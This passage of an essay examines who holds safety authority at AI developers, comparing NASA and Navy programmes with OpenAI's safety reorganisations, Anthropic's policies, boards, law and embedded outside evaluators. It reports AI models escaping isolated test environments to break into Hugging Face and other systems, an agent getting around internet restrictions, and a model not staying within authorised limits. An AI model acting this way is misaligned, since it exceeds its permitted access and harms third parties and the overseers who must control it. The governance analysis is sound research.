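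An inquiry's conclusions can also depend on who writes them. In a chapter comparing the Columbia and Challenger accidents, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had never fixed the institutional causes of the Challenger accident. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), the chapter's main author was Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who had written a well-known book about Challenger. The two reports are therefore not fully independent, because someone who has spent years explaining one accident may be quick to see the same causes in the next. However, Vaughan knew the subject better than almost anyone, and the board had plenty of other evidence.

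The Columbia board compared NASA with organisations that had good records, to avoid looking only at failures. Besides the two Navy programmes, it chose the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that checks rockets for the US Air Force and has no responsibility for their cost or schedule. The board reported that 2.9% of launches with this checking failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial launches. But the figures came from a briefing at one of the corporation's own forums, and the two groups of rockets may have differed in age, design and budget. The board also chose all three organisations because they were successful, and did not look for any that had failed despite having an independent technical authority.

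The Navy cases show that safety can hold up when one leader is responsible for both safety and performance, and that it does not always need an organisation of its own. Naval Reactors had the first arrangement, while SUBSAFE had a safety office and a technical representative inside the directorate that oversaw submarine maintenance. In both programmes, people with technical knowledge can refuse to approve something, and those who want to go ahead must show that it is safe. NASA's safety staff had neither advantage in January 2003.

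Both programmes also cover fairly stable technology, whose requirements engineers can write down in advance. For example, inspectors can check that a weld has a valid test record before the submarine leaves port. AI developers do not yet have a comparable list of requirements for a new model, so a technical authority at an AI company would have to rely much more on judgement. Deadline pressure can sway judgement more easily than it can override a written rule, so it matters more who pays the people making these judgements and whether they can run their own tests.

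## OpenAI's reorganisations of its safety teams

OpenAI has tried both separating and integrating its safety work. It set up specialist safety teams in 2023, and has since closed three teams and put its remaining safety staff under its research chief. Journalists have followed these changes closely, so it is fairly clear who led the work at each stage. The effect on safety is much less clear, because OpenAI seldom explains who made a decision, and its models, managers and finances were changing at the same time.

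### Three teams and a promise of computing power

OpenAI's head of trust and safety, Dave Willner, stepped down in July 2023. According to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), the company gave up looking for a successor and replaced his division with three teams. Safety Systems worked on releasing models safely, Preparedness assessed the dangers of new models, and Superalignment looked for ways to control future AI systems more intelligent than people.

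Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, led its Superalignment team, to which the company had pledged 20% of its computing power, according to The Next Web. Both men left in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing time. He also wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as reported in The Verge's *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’*. OpenAI moved the team's remaining members into its other research groups, Fortune (2024) reported, and soon afterwards created a board safety committee. Holmes, in The Information, thought the new structure gave more power directly to Sam Altman, the chief executive.

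OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The team had advised on how prepared the company and the rest of the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Some of its work went to the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, according to Fortune (2024), but Brundage did not say where the team's other members would go.

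People were also leaving without any reorganisation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) in August that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained. He described those who left as "individually giving up". Rosie Campbell, another safety researcher, left at the end of the year. She later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that she left after the company had disbanded two safety teams, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*.

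OpenAI responds that the work continued elsewhere. Zico Kolter, a member of its board, testified in the same case that other teams had taken over some of the research, and that about 200 people worked on safety (*About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*). That would be about 4% of the company, which had roughly 4,500 employees according to *OpenAI*, an organisation chart from March 2026 by Palazzolo, Muppidi and Gardizy. Kolter's figure includes people who write rules for the models' behaviour and investigate misuse, while Kokotajlo counted a narrower group. We therefore cannot tell from the two figures whether work on the most serious risks grew or shrank.

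### A committee to decide on safeguards

In March 2025 OpenAI widened the job of Mark Chen, its chief research officer, to include "the limits of performance and safety", according to heise online's *All about global growth*. He was also supposed to bring research and product development closer together.

That spring the head of Preparedness, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left his post and became an intern on a team applying AI to health care. A spokesperson said in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* that OpenAI had put all its safety governance under one committee, the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal. She had already led it for two months, and her work included deciding which safeguards a model needed.

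This reform merged decisions about safety without merging the teams that did the research and testing. The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on catastrophic risks, sets danger levels for a model's abilities and the safeguards required at each level. Under this policy, the committee only makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides.

Separate teams had also caused problems. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures had been "very siloed", and that it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised or who was working on it. In April 2025, well before the 2026 merger, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. When Obsolete asked about this, the company referred to its updated framework.

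In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead Preparedness. News also emerged that month that it had disbanded Mission Alignment, a team created in September 2024. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the seven members moved to other teams and that their leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". The team's purpose was to promote OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, although The Next Web describes it as Superalignment's successor. Closing a team of seven with that purpose probably had little effect on how thoroughly OpenAI tested its models, but its members no longer had the job of reminding colleagues of an aim other than revenue.

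### Safety moves under research

The Information reported that in spring 2026 Altman told staff he was giving up direct oversight of safety and security to concentrate on fundraising, supply chains and building data centres. According to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* (2026), Chen took over safety and Greg Brockman, the company's president, took over security. Intelligibberish is an obscure site that credits The Information for these details, but its account is consistent with Chen later telling staff about the next reorganisation.

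That reorganisation came in July. Zeff reported in Wired that Johannes Heidecke, who had led Safety Systems since 2024, was leaving and that all the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, who had been vice-president of research and head of alignment (the work of making models act as people intend), became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, became interim head of safety systems under her. Glaese reports to Chen, according to aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*.

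If these accounts are right, the head of safety systems worked under Altman's direct oversight, but within months there were two managers between them, both responsible for research. A safety specialist who disagrees with a launch now has more people to persuade before the chief executive hears about it. But Glaese comes from safety research and should be able to judge a technical warning for herself, which was one of the strengths of the directors of Naval Reactors.

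By July, Brockman was leading the product teams and also taking charge of how OpenAI sold its products, according to Zeff. Unless the spring arrangement had changed, the people who protect the company's models from theft reported to the executive with the most direct interest in selling them. This reporting line received much less attention than the merger of safety and research, although a product executive has more obvious reasons than a research executive to find a precaution inconvenient.

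OpenAI reorganised again in November 2026, closing its robotics team. Robotics research went to Chen, while applied robotics and hardware went to Brockman, according to Ryan in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*. The company argued that its general models no longer needed a separate robotics group. The change did not concern safety staff, but it suggests that OpenAI prefers to fold specialist teams into large divisions, whatever they work on. It also gave more responsibilities to two executives who already oversaw safety and security.

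### The dispute over Preparedness

OpenAI's Preparedness team still had its own head after the July merger, Engadget reported at the time in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and given its work to senior staff in existing teams, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks.

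OpenAI denied this on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said in a statement that The Next Web added to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The statement said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for its earlier version and said the only change was Scandinaro's departure as head of Preparedness. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web updated its story.

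Scandinaro stopped leading Preparedness after about five months but stayed at OpenAI to work on the consequences of AI systems that improve themselves. Separate leaders now handle the main types of catastrophic risk, and the work continues. None of this is disputed, but people disagree about whether those leaders and their staff still form a team, and whether they worked in much the same way before.

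For safety, it matters more who puts the findings together. Suppose one group finds that a new model can discover flaws in software, and another finds that it can run long experiments without help. Neither ability may look alarming alone, but a model with both could keep searching for flaws and improving its methods for weeks. Someone has to notice the combination, which was an obvious job for a head of Preparedness. It now seems to fall to Jain, who also runs the rest of safety systems. In its original article, TNW complained that no single team had a complete view any more. By OpenAI's account, one person still does, but she has less time for it than Scandinaro had.

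### Earlier influence or lost independence

Chen justified the July merger by saying that OpenAI had begun training models faster and releasing them more often. As a result, he told staff in the memo that Zeff saw, the company had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product, and launch decisions". Brockman similarly defended the changes to Preparedness as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

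This is close to Thompson's argument for grouping people who pass work back and forth. If OpenAI changes a model every few days, a separate department may still be testing a version the engineers have already replaced. TNW adds, in fairness to OpenAI, that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings without acting on them. That resembles Woods's complaint about safety offices that raise objections but offer little help.

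But the faster releases Chen described are also a reason to worry about the merger, because OpenAI now spends more time close to a launch, when testing and product work compete most. In arguing for the merger, Chen did not explain who would prevail if Jain wanted another month and the product teams wanted to launch.

Critics of integration cite OpenAI's history, especially Leike's remark about shiny products. The remark is good evidence that safety staff felt they were losing, but poor evidence against integration, because he was describing the period when Superalignment was a separate team. The team had prominent leaders and a promised share of OpenAI's computing power, yet by his account it could not always get what it needed. Leike joined Anthropic later that month, so he has since had an interest in unfavourable comparisons with OpenAI, but his complaint was specific. It suggests that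 a separate safety team also needs control of its resources.

Heidecke, Achiam, Agarwal and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, all left or announced that they were leaving in the summer of 2026. The number of departures alone does not show that they were a reaction to the merger, or that OpenAI was pushing out safety staff, because many commercial executives left too. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that the chief revenue officer, the former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy left within about a month, as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. An unnamed source told Axios that insiders saw the exits as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders, though the company's supporters might say that in any case. OpenAI did lose much of its experience of earlier launches in the same few weeks.

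Some critics blame OpenAI's leadership and culture more than its structure. The newsletter Obsolete's *The AI race was already out of control* holds Altman and Brockman most responsible, because they stayed while a succession of safety leaders came and went. David Robinson, who helped write the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, resigned and published his reasons in the Atlantic on 3 October. According to CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*, he blamed a culture of moving quickly and fixing problems after release, and called for safeguards more like those in nuclear power and aviation. In his three and a half years at OpenAI, Robinson saw both the separate safety teams and the start of their merger. If he is right that the same habits lasted throughout, moving the safety staff again would not be enough to change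 them.

### Pauses and restrictions after the merger

The merger soon seemed to face a severe test when, in July, models in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that an unreleased research model was the main cause and that the models were running with reduced safeguards.

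The attack came within days of reports of the merger, so it would be unfair to blame either structure for it. OpenAI must have built most of the test environment before Glaese took over, and TNW reports that the breakout had gone on for months before anyone caught it. But Chen had reportedly overseen safety since the spring, so safety was not clearly independent under the older arrangement either. The failure also happened during testing, and nobody has suggested that a product manager refused a safety officer's request for a delay.

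OpenAI's later decisions are more informative. The table draws on six sources dated August or September 2026: OpenAI's *Path to Astra*; Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* and *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*; Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* and *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*; and the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. GPT-6 Astra was the company's next main model, and GPT-6.1 Astra was its planned successor.

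| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might have reached the "critical" danger level for cyberattacks |
| 18 August (announced) | Paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack |
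| 1 September | Limited Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers | OpenAI's decision to rate Astra as its first model at the critical level |
| By 25 September | Said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | An agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access on 20 September |
| 28 September (reported) | Shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits |

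Somebody at OpenAI clearly had the power to stop work and used it when the company had strong commercial reasons to keep going. That counts against the simplest version of the critics' case, in which a merged safety team can never delay anything. But a chief executive can stop work at any company, and the public accounts do not show whether safety staff could have done so against the wishes of the people running research or products. TNW noted in August that OpenAI had not said who made that month's decision. Later accounts also attribute decisions to the company without naming a person or committee. By contrast, the public knew who had objected to NASA's launch of Discovery in 2006 and who had overruled them.

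The attack best explains the August pauses. OpenAI had just learned that its controls could not contain its own models, and any management would have found it hard to carry on as before. It also faced outside pressure. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models...*, reported on 25 July that the models might have reached a danger level at which OpenAI's own policy required a temporary halt. The pauses came after that warning, so they may reflect OpenAI's late compliance with its own policy more than early action by its safety team.

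The restrictions on Astra, by contrast, follow from a written threshold. OpenAI had defined the critical level for cyber abilities before the merger, and once it decided that Astra had reached that level, releasing the full abilities to everyone would have openly breached its own policy. This resembles the US Navy's SUBSAFE rule on missing test records. The threshold was looser than a Navy rule, though, because people at OpenAI still had to judge whether the model had crossed it and which safeguards were good enough. OpenAI began releasing Astra in restricted form two days after rating it critical. A supporter would say this shows that the safeguards were ready. A critic could reply that the launch changed in form but was hardly delayed, and that an agent escaped its internet restrictions less than three weeks later.

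The best evidence for the merged structure is that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch, after internal tests found a fault. Safety staff look for this kind of fault, and customers might not notice it for some time. Yet the tests seem to have acted as the final checkpoint that Chen wanted to move beyond, since the problem stopped a release that was only weeks away. This may be because the merger was less than three months old and the company had probably settled much of the model's design before July. A model that OpenAI planned, trained and tested entirely under Glaese would be a fairer test of influence earlier in development.

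OpenAI made even this decision under unusual conditions. It had suffered two embarrassing failures of control in a little over two months and was preparing to sell shares. Another attack by one of its models could have cost it far more than a late release, so commercial caution and safety both favoured delay. The company would probably have held back the model under almost any structure.

Legal and political pressure may have contributed to OpenAI's pauses, but it explains them less well than the incidents do, because the pressure lasted for months whereas the pauses closely followed particular failures and test results. No US law required OpenAI to pause. Since January 2026, however, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines for violations, so OpenAI could have faced legal trouble as well as criticism if it had ignored its own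 threshold. Members of Congress were also asking questions about the attacks, and 42 state attorneys general had opened an investigation, although their subpoena concerned advertising, user data and internal policies.

OpenAI describes its policy in general terms. CNA reports that the company says it makes sure models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* adds that the company had notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents. OpenAI had reasons not to tell so many outsiders about its failures, so the notifications are some evidence that it took them seriously. They do not show whether the head of safety could have demanded a pause before the first of those agents escaped.

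### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In early October, news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety and alignment. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and that had investigated the Hugging Face attack. He and Balesni also studied whether people can monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

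OpenAI said at first that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. The Wall Street Journal's sources said the allegation involved sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Korbak wrote that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. He was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but received no details and nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning.

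The three published a letter to the company's safety committees on 8 October. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and say they stayed within their job mandates. They say OpenAI was still writing its rules on working with outsiders during the METR investigation. They write that Balesni had been discussing limits on hard-to-monitor models with other companies, that directors and senior executives knew about this, and that he had removed sensitive details from what he shared. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove that access, accidentally opened a sensitive message before it did, and told the executive within minutes.

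The letter asks OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to support open discussion with independent safety organisations. It also asks for clear rules on how employees may work with those organisations.

OpenAI replied the next day in a statement reproduced by Financial Express. The company said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", but did not say what the further breach was. It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns, agreed that the industry should preserve monitoring, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

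The available evidence does not show who is right. All three had criticised the company or warned publicly about AI, and Korbak's account of an unwritten, unexplained accusation is troubling if accurate. But by the researchers' own count, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition calling for slower AI development, so public disagreement with the company's pace was evidently common. A company may also have legal reasons not to describe an employee's misconduct, as thezvi acknowledges. OpenAI's agreement with the letter's recommendations is weak evidence either way, because rejecting them would have been awkward.

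The dismissals could affect safety even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Korbak's job required him to talk to METR, and colleagues with similar jobs now have to guess how much they may say. Many will say less to avoid trouble. This matters more under the merged structure, because a researcher who thinks that Glaese or Chen has made a mistake has fewer senior people to approach who do not work for them. Employees can also take a warning to an outside evaluator, but only if they know what they are allowed to tell it. Publishing the rules requested in the letter would reduce the uncertainty without revealing anything about the three cases.

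## Safety authority at other AI developers and independent checks on it

OpenAI's main rivals also leave the final decision about a risky model to their own executives or internal committees. Anthropic has published the most about who those people are. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) have published risk policies, but little about who can overrule whom.

### Who can hold back a model

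The table relies mainly on four policies: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (October 2024), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Meta's Frontier AI Framework (both February 2025), and xAI's Risk Management Framework (August 2025). Companies revise these policies often, so some details may have changed.

| Developer | Who leads safety | Who decides about a risky model | Where an employee can appeal |
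|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, leads much of the work | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | The officer takes anonymous reports and tells the board about serious breaches |
| Google DeepMind | Shane Legg, a co-founder, has led its council on AGI safety | One or more internal councils | No public procedure |
| Meta | No single head named in the policy | Unnamed senior managers | No public procedure |
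| xAI | A planned "risk owner" for each major danger | Not public | Government agencies, for imminent threats |

McCandlish described his role in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but did not name his manager. In October 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, its Responsible Scaling Officer. Kaplan was also the chief science officer, so he had a senior role in building the models he had authority to stop. OpenAI has had a similar arrangement since July 2026. A co-founder is harder to dismiss than a hired safety manager, which should make it easier for him to object, but he also owns part of the company and gains when it grows.

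Google DeepMind's framework mentions three councils that might approve the plan for handling a model with a dangerous ability, but it does not specify which of them must agree. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing a safety report on it. The councils may have finished their review before the release, but outsiders could not check this.

Mark Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, so directors who overruled him could lose their seats. NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of the risk reviews for changes to its apps. Product teams had previously needed a human reviewer's approval to launch a change. Meta said people would still examine new or complicated risks. The reviews mostly concerned features of Facebook and Instagram, so they are only indirect evidence of how Meta handles its most advanced models.

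There is even less evidence about xAI. A former employee told The Verge in February 2026 that safety was a dead organisation there. Former employees may judge a company harshly, but xAI has published too little for outsiders to assess the claim.

Employees who lose an argument can also use a whistleblowing procedure, if they know how it works. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, welcomed Anthropic's decision to publish its procedure. Until then, only OpenAI had done so, while Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta had published parts of theirs or nothing.

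### How Anthropic shifted effort in 2026

Anthropic's 2024 policy revision kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, according to the announcement copied in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace.

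Even if that argument is right, the change weakens the position of anyone inside the company who wants to stop. Under the old rule, a safety officer only had to show that the safeguards were inadequate. Now she may also have to show that Anthropic is comfortably ahead of its rivals, and the people running research and products know more about that than she does. In return, outsiders get more information, because Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports on its models and independent reviewers examine parts of them.

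On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during misconfigured tests. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it reported that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

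Moving the engineers shows an advantage of integration. A separate safety office could have asked for help, but only someone in charge of both products and security could reassign that many people quickly. That person can also move them back, however. Much of the work also benefits customers, who want a service that stays online and protects their data. Safety and product work help each other in these tasks, as in the earlier toy model, so even a company that cared mainly about sales might have made the transfer. The transfer is therefore weak evidence about what Anthropic would do for a safety measure that only costs money.

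The pauses did not stop Anthropic from training new models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR learned of three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October. Outsiders cannot tell whether a safety officer demanded Anthropic's pauses or OpenAI's.

### What responsible-AI staff have told researchers

Company policies describe who should have authority, and interviews with staff give some idea of who has it in practice. However, most of the published research predates current models and concerns fairness, privacy and similar harms.

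Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations on four continents for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*. Many described companies that acted mostly after bad publicity or pressure from a regulator. Some of the responsible AI work depended on volunteers who did it on top of their normal jobs, and managers didn't count it when judging their performance. The practitioners wanted companies to look for harms earlier and to include this work in performance reviews.

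For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed about 25 people responsible for bringing ethics into technology products. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches and to express their results in the numbers managers rewarded. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on to hear about new products and persuade engineers. Because they had little formal authority, they had to use up personal goodwill to raise a problem. Ali and colleagues concluded that this put the risk of raising problems on individuals, especially those from marginalised backgrounds.

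Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict the findings about numbers, but it does not account for the finding about reorganisations. OpenAI has changed its safety structure almost every year since 2023. Even if each change made sense, a tester may have needed months to learn whom to call when a model behaved strangely, and then had to learn it again after the next change.

*It's about power* (Widder et al., 2023) studied software workers more broadly, using 115 survey responses and 21 interviews. Even fairly powerful engineers often could not resolve their ethical concerns, partly because they feared for their jobs or immigration status, so training people to recognise a problem does little good if they cannot act on it.

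All three studies have similar weaknesses. People with a grievance may be more willing to talk, and the researchers mostly could not hear from the managers who had turned those people down. None of the studies compared staff who reported to a product executive with staff who reported to someone independent. The studies support the claim that a team without authority will struggle, but cannot show which reporting line would give it more authority.

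### An internal auditor who answers to the board

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett suggests that AI developers adopt the three lines model used by banks and other large companies. The first line is the researchers and product teams who create the risks and must manage them every day. The second is risk and compliance specialists, who advise those teams, set standards and check their work. The third is internal auditors, who test whether the first two lines' controls work.

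An auditor can check a developer's safety process without having to find dangerous behaviour herself. She might pick ten recent launches and find out whether each had a completed safety test, who approved any exception, and whether the engineers fixed the faults they had promised to fix. If four of the ten tests finished after the launch date, she can report a serious problem without being an expert on the models.

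In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett argues that the auditor should report to the board of directors instead of senior management, so that directors have a source of information other than the executives they supervise. Employees could also take complaints to the auditor. Schuett acknowledges that auditing slows work down, that executives may still capture the auditors, and that auditors may lack the skill to recognise a bad process.

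The model helps explain what can go wrong in a merger such as OpenAI's. Safety researchers who train AI models to behave well do first-line work, while those who judge whether a model is safe enough to release belong to the second line. If both groups report to the same research executive, she is checking work she is also responsible for. Schuett's design would allow the first group to sit within research, but would protect the second group's independence and have someone outside both groups audit them.

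There is little evidence yet on how the model would work at an AI developer. Banks already had risk managers and internal auditors before the 2008 crisis, and the Dodd-Frank study found that forcing banks to create risk posts did not make them safer. An audit department could also fail to make an AI developer safer if the board ignored its reports.

### Boards and trusts

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the closest thing the company has to a body that can review and overrule its executives' decisions. The committee originally included the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he left it in September 2024 and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, became its chair. The committee is part of the non-profit foundation that controls the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general secured a commitment that the committee could require safety measures,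 including halting a model's release.

The following month, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever used that power, because its proceedings are confidential. The committee may have good reasons for confidentiality, but outsiders cannot tell whether it often insists on changes or approves everything.

OpenAI strengthened the committee's expertise in September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined both it and the foundation's board. Christiano once led alignment research at the company and later founded the organisation from which METR grew. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at about 15% within three years, and wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He did not intend his appointment as an endorsement, and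 asked people to judge developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify. His views and technical background should make him hard to reassure with a vague briefing, but he still depends on OpenAI's staff to tell him what is happening.

Anthropic instead has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company and have the right to elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. The trustees do not review individual models, but they influence the company by choosing directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company planned to sell shares to the public in November 2026. It will matter more who can assemble that majority once there are new shareholders.

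OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, without consulting investors, but it could not make the dismissal last. On 17 November 2023 the directors removed him, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Within days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. The crisis also put at risk a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and from which many employees stood to make money. Altman returned after five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

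The directors had prepared badly and gave staff and investors little explanation, so potential supporters had nothing to weigh against their loyalty to Altman and their own finances. A board with detailed evidence might have done better. The case is also a poor test of a safety veto, because a law firm hired by OpenAI later concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. Delaying one model would threaten employees much less than removing their chief executive, so a safety committee might succeed where the 2023 board failed. But directors considering a confrontation now know that staff and investors can defeat them.

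### Duties in European and Californian law

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to regulating the reporting line. It sets out an allocation of duties that regulators will presume to be adequate. A board committee or similar body oversees the most serious risks, and the managers whose work creates those risks must deal with them. A senior executive, who must not also run research or product development, supports and monitors this work. Someone else, such as the head of internal audit, checks whether the whole system works. This allocation closely resembles the three lines model.

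OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The accounts of OpenAI's July merger name only research leaders above the safety teams. OpenAI could still follow the code by giving the monitoring role to an executive outside research, or it could try to show regulators that another arrangement is as good. The code also requires independent outside evaluation of the most advanced models, with exceptions, including one for developers that have searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

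California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets each company decide how to organize safety authority. The largest developers must publish a safety framework that explains their internal governance and their use of outside assessors, and must report serious incidents to the state. The law does not require an independent audit. It protects employees who work on serious risks if they report a danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send monthly updates to anyone who uses the channel and tell its directors about the reports at least every quarter, which makes it harder for managers to suppress a warning.

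The state can also act as a critic with access to evidence. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI has not yet answered these allegations at trial. If it does, lawyers may obtain the kind of internal evidence that accident inquiries use.

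### METR inside Anthropic

Courts and inquiries usually act after something has gone wrong. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company while it was still building its models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Both companies also signed the White House Accord that month, which commits them to outside assessment.

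Anthropic explained in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that an embedded evaluator would have access comparable to an employee's. This job would be much wider than testing a finished model, because the evaluator could watch a model during training, talk to staff, follow the decisions about its release, and check whether the company kept its promises.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR began in October with six of METR's people. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes their access as employee-like. They have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material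 or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in certain narrow categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thought the removal was justified.

METR reached these terms after a dispute. Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open in the talks, according to a source cited in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the biological and chemical weapons section of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

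Anthropic compares the programme to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But bank examiners work for the government and can order a bank to change, whereas Anthropic chose METR, which can only write a report. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs adds that large banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people cannot audit a leading AI developer. They will not be able to read most of its work.

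An earlier METR investigation gives some idea of what outsiders can achieve. Over about 11 weeks, METR researchers studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The investigation was separate from the new programme but also involved internal data and staff interviews. METR estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8).

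In its public August risk report, Anthropic estimated the effect of AI on its research at less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version, which METR also read, was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

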